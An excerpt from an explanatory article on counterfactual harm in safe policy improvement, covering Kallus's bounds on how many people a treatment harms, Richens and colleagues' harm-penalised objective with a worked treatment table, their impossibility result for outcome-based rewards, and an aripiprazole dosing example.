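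This example favours methods that decide state by state. The held-out test compares overall averages, so a policy that gives everyone the new treatment could pass. Adv-Soft-SPIBB requires the new policy to be estimated to do at least as well as the doctors' in every recorded state, so it would keep older patients on the old treatment if the estimates were accurate. Neither method protects a group that the records don't distinguish.

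Kallus applied the limits to a French experiment that gave unemployed people standard benefits, public counselling or private counselling. Switching from private to public counselling slightly raised the average chance of finding work within six months. Without information about the participants, the data were consistent with the switch harming no one. With their recorded features, the lower limit on the share harmed was above zero even after allowing for sampling error, so some people must have been able to find work within six months with private counselling but not with public counselling. The features were only weakly informative, and the range between the limits remained wide.

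Even a positive lower limit doesn't identify these people. Kallus suggests looking first at groups that do worse on average, such as the old patients above. But a fall in their survival from 40% to 34% could mean that the treatment killed 6% and saved nobody, or that it killed 40% and saved 34%. The fraction harmed can be calculated exactly only in special cases, such as when all patients with the same features have the same outcome under one of the treatments.

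### Equal survival, unequal harm

*Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) gives the example of a disease that kills half of all untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the rest. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills the other 20%. The table assumes that a patient's response to treatment is independent of whether they would have survived without it.

| Per 100 patients | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
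|---|---|---|
| Survive with or without treatment | 50 | 40 |
| Survive only because of treatment | 30 | 40 |
| Die only because of treatment | 0 | 10 |
| Die with or without treatment | 20 | 10 |
| Total survivors | 80 | 80 |
| Limits on the number harmed, from survival data alone | 0 to 20 | 0 to 20 |

Richens and colleagues define *counterfactual harm* as how much better off a person would have been under a default action, counting people who gained as zero and averaging over everyone. With no treatment as the default, the harm is 0 for Treatment 1 and 10 per 100 patients for Treatment 2. They subtract λ times this harm from the expected utility. Any λ above zero favours Treatment 1, whereas the two are equal under a guarantee on survival.

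They prove that no reward based only on the situation, the action and the outcome can avoid such harm in every environment. They construct two environments that match in how often each action leads to each outcome. In one, a certain action does more harm than an equally good alternative, and in the other it does less. The reward ranks the two actions the same way in both environments, so in at least one of them a learner that maximises it can pick the more harmful action. The result applies to the return in safe policy improvement and to any additional cost signal of the same form.

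Penalising risk does not solve this. In another of their examples, an AI assistant manages an investment for a user called Alice. An assistant that penalises variance would shrink or even cancel her investment rather than make a trade that adds $10 whatever happens. Most of the variance comes from the market, but the assistant counts all of it against the investment. An assistant that penalises counterfactual harm never lowers her expected return.

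But counterfactual harm can't be calculated from outcome data either. It requires a causal model of how the same person would respond to each action, and two models with different amounts of harm can fit the data equally well. When the model is unknown, Richens and colleagues suggest using the upper limit on harm instead. That limit is 20 for both treatments in the table. With λ = 2, both score 80 − 40 = 40, below the 50 for no treatment, so a program using this limit would reject even Treatment 1, which harms nobody.

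Richens and colleagues used data from randomised trials to build a causal model of how patients respond to the antipsychotic aripiprazole. They found that the dose with the best average effect was 19.3 mg a day, but that a somewhat lower dose would reduce harm by 90% and the average benefit by only 2%. This result depends on the model's assumption about how the same patient would respond at different doses, which ordinary trial data cannot confirm.

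Researchers disagree about how to define harm. Under a rival definition, an action is harmful if its outcome is worse than a default level and another available action would have led to a better outcome. Richens and colleagues object that this definition counts some harmless actions as harmful and is too hard to compute except in simple models.

The amount of harm also depends on the default. Suppose the doctors already use Treatment 1 and patients respond to the two treatments independently. In every 100 patients, switching to Treatment 2 then kills 16 who would have lived and saves 16 who would have died. Even an exact copy of the doctors' policy can harm individuals, compared with what their own doctors would have done. In the antibiotic example, if doctors choose B for a random 10% of patients, a program that copies them picks its own random 10%, as would a second team of doctors with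 the same habits. Either way, 18% of patients get a different drug from the one their own doctor would have chosen.
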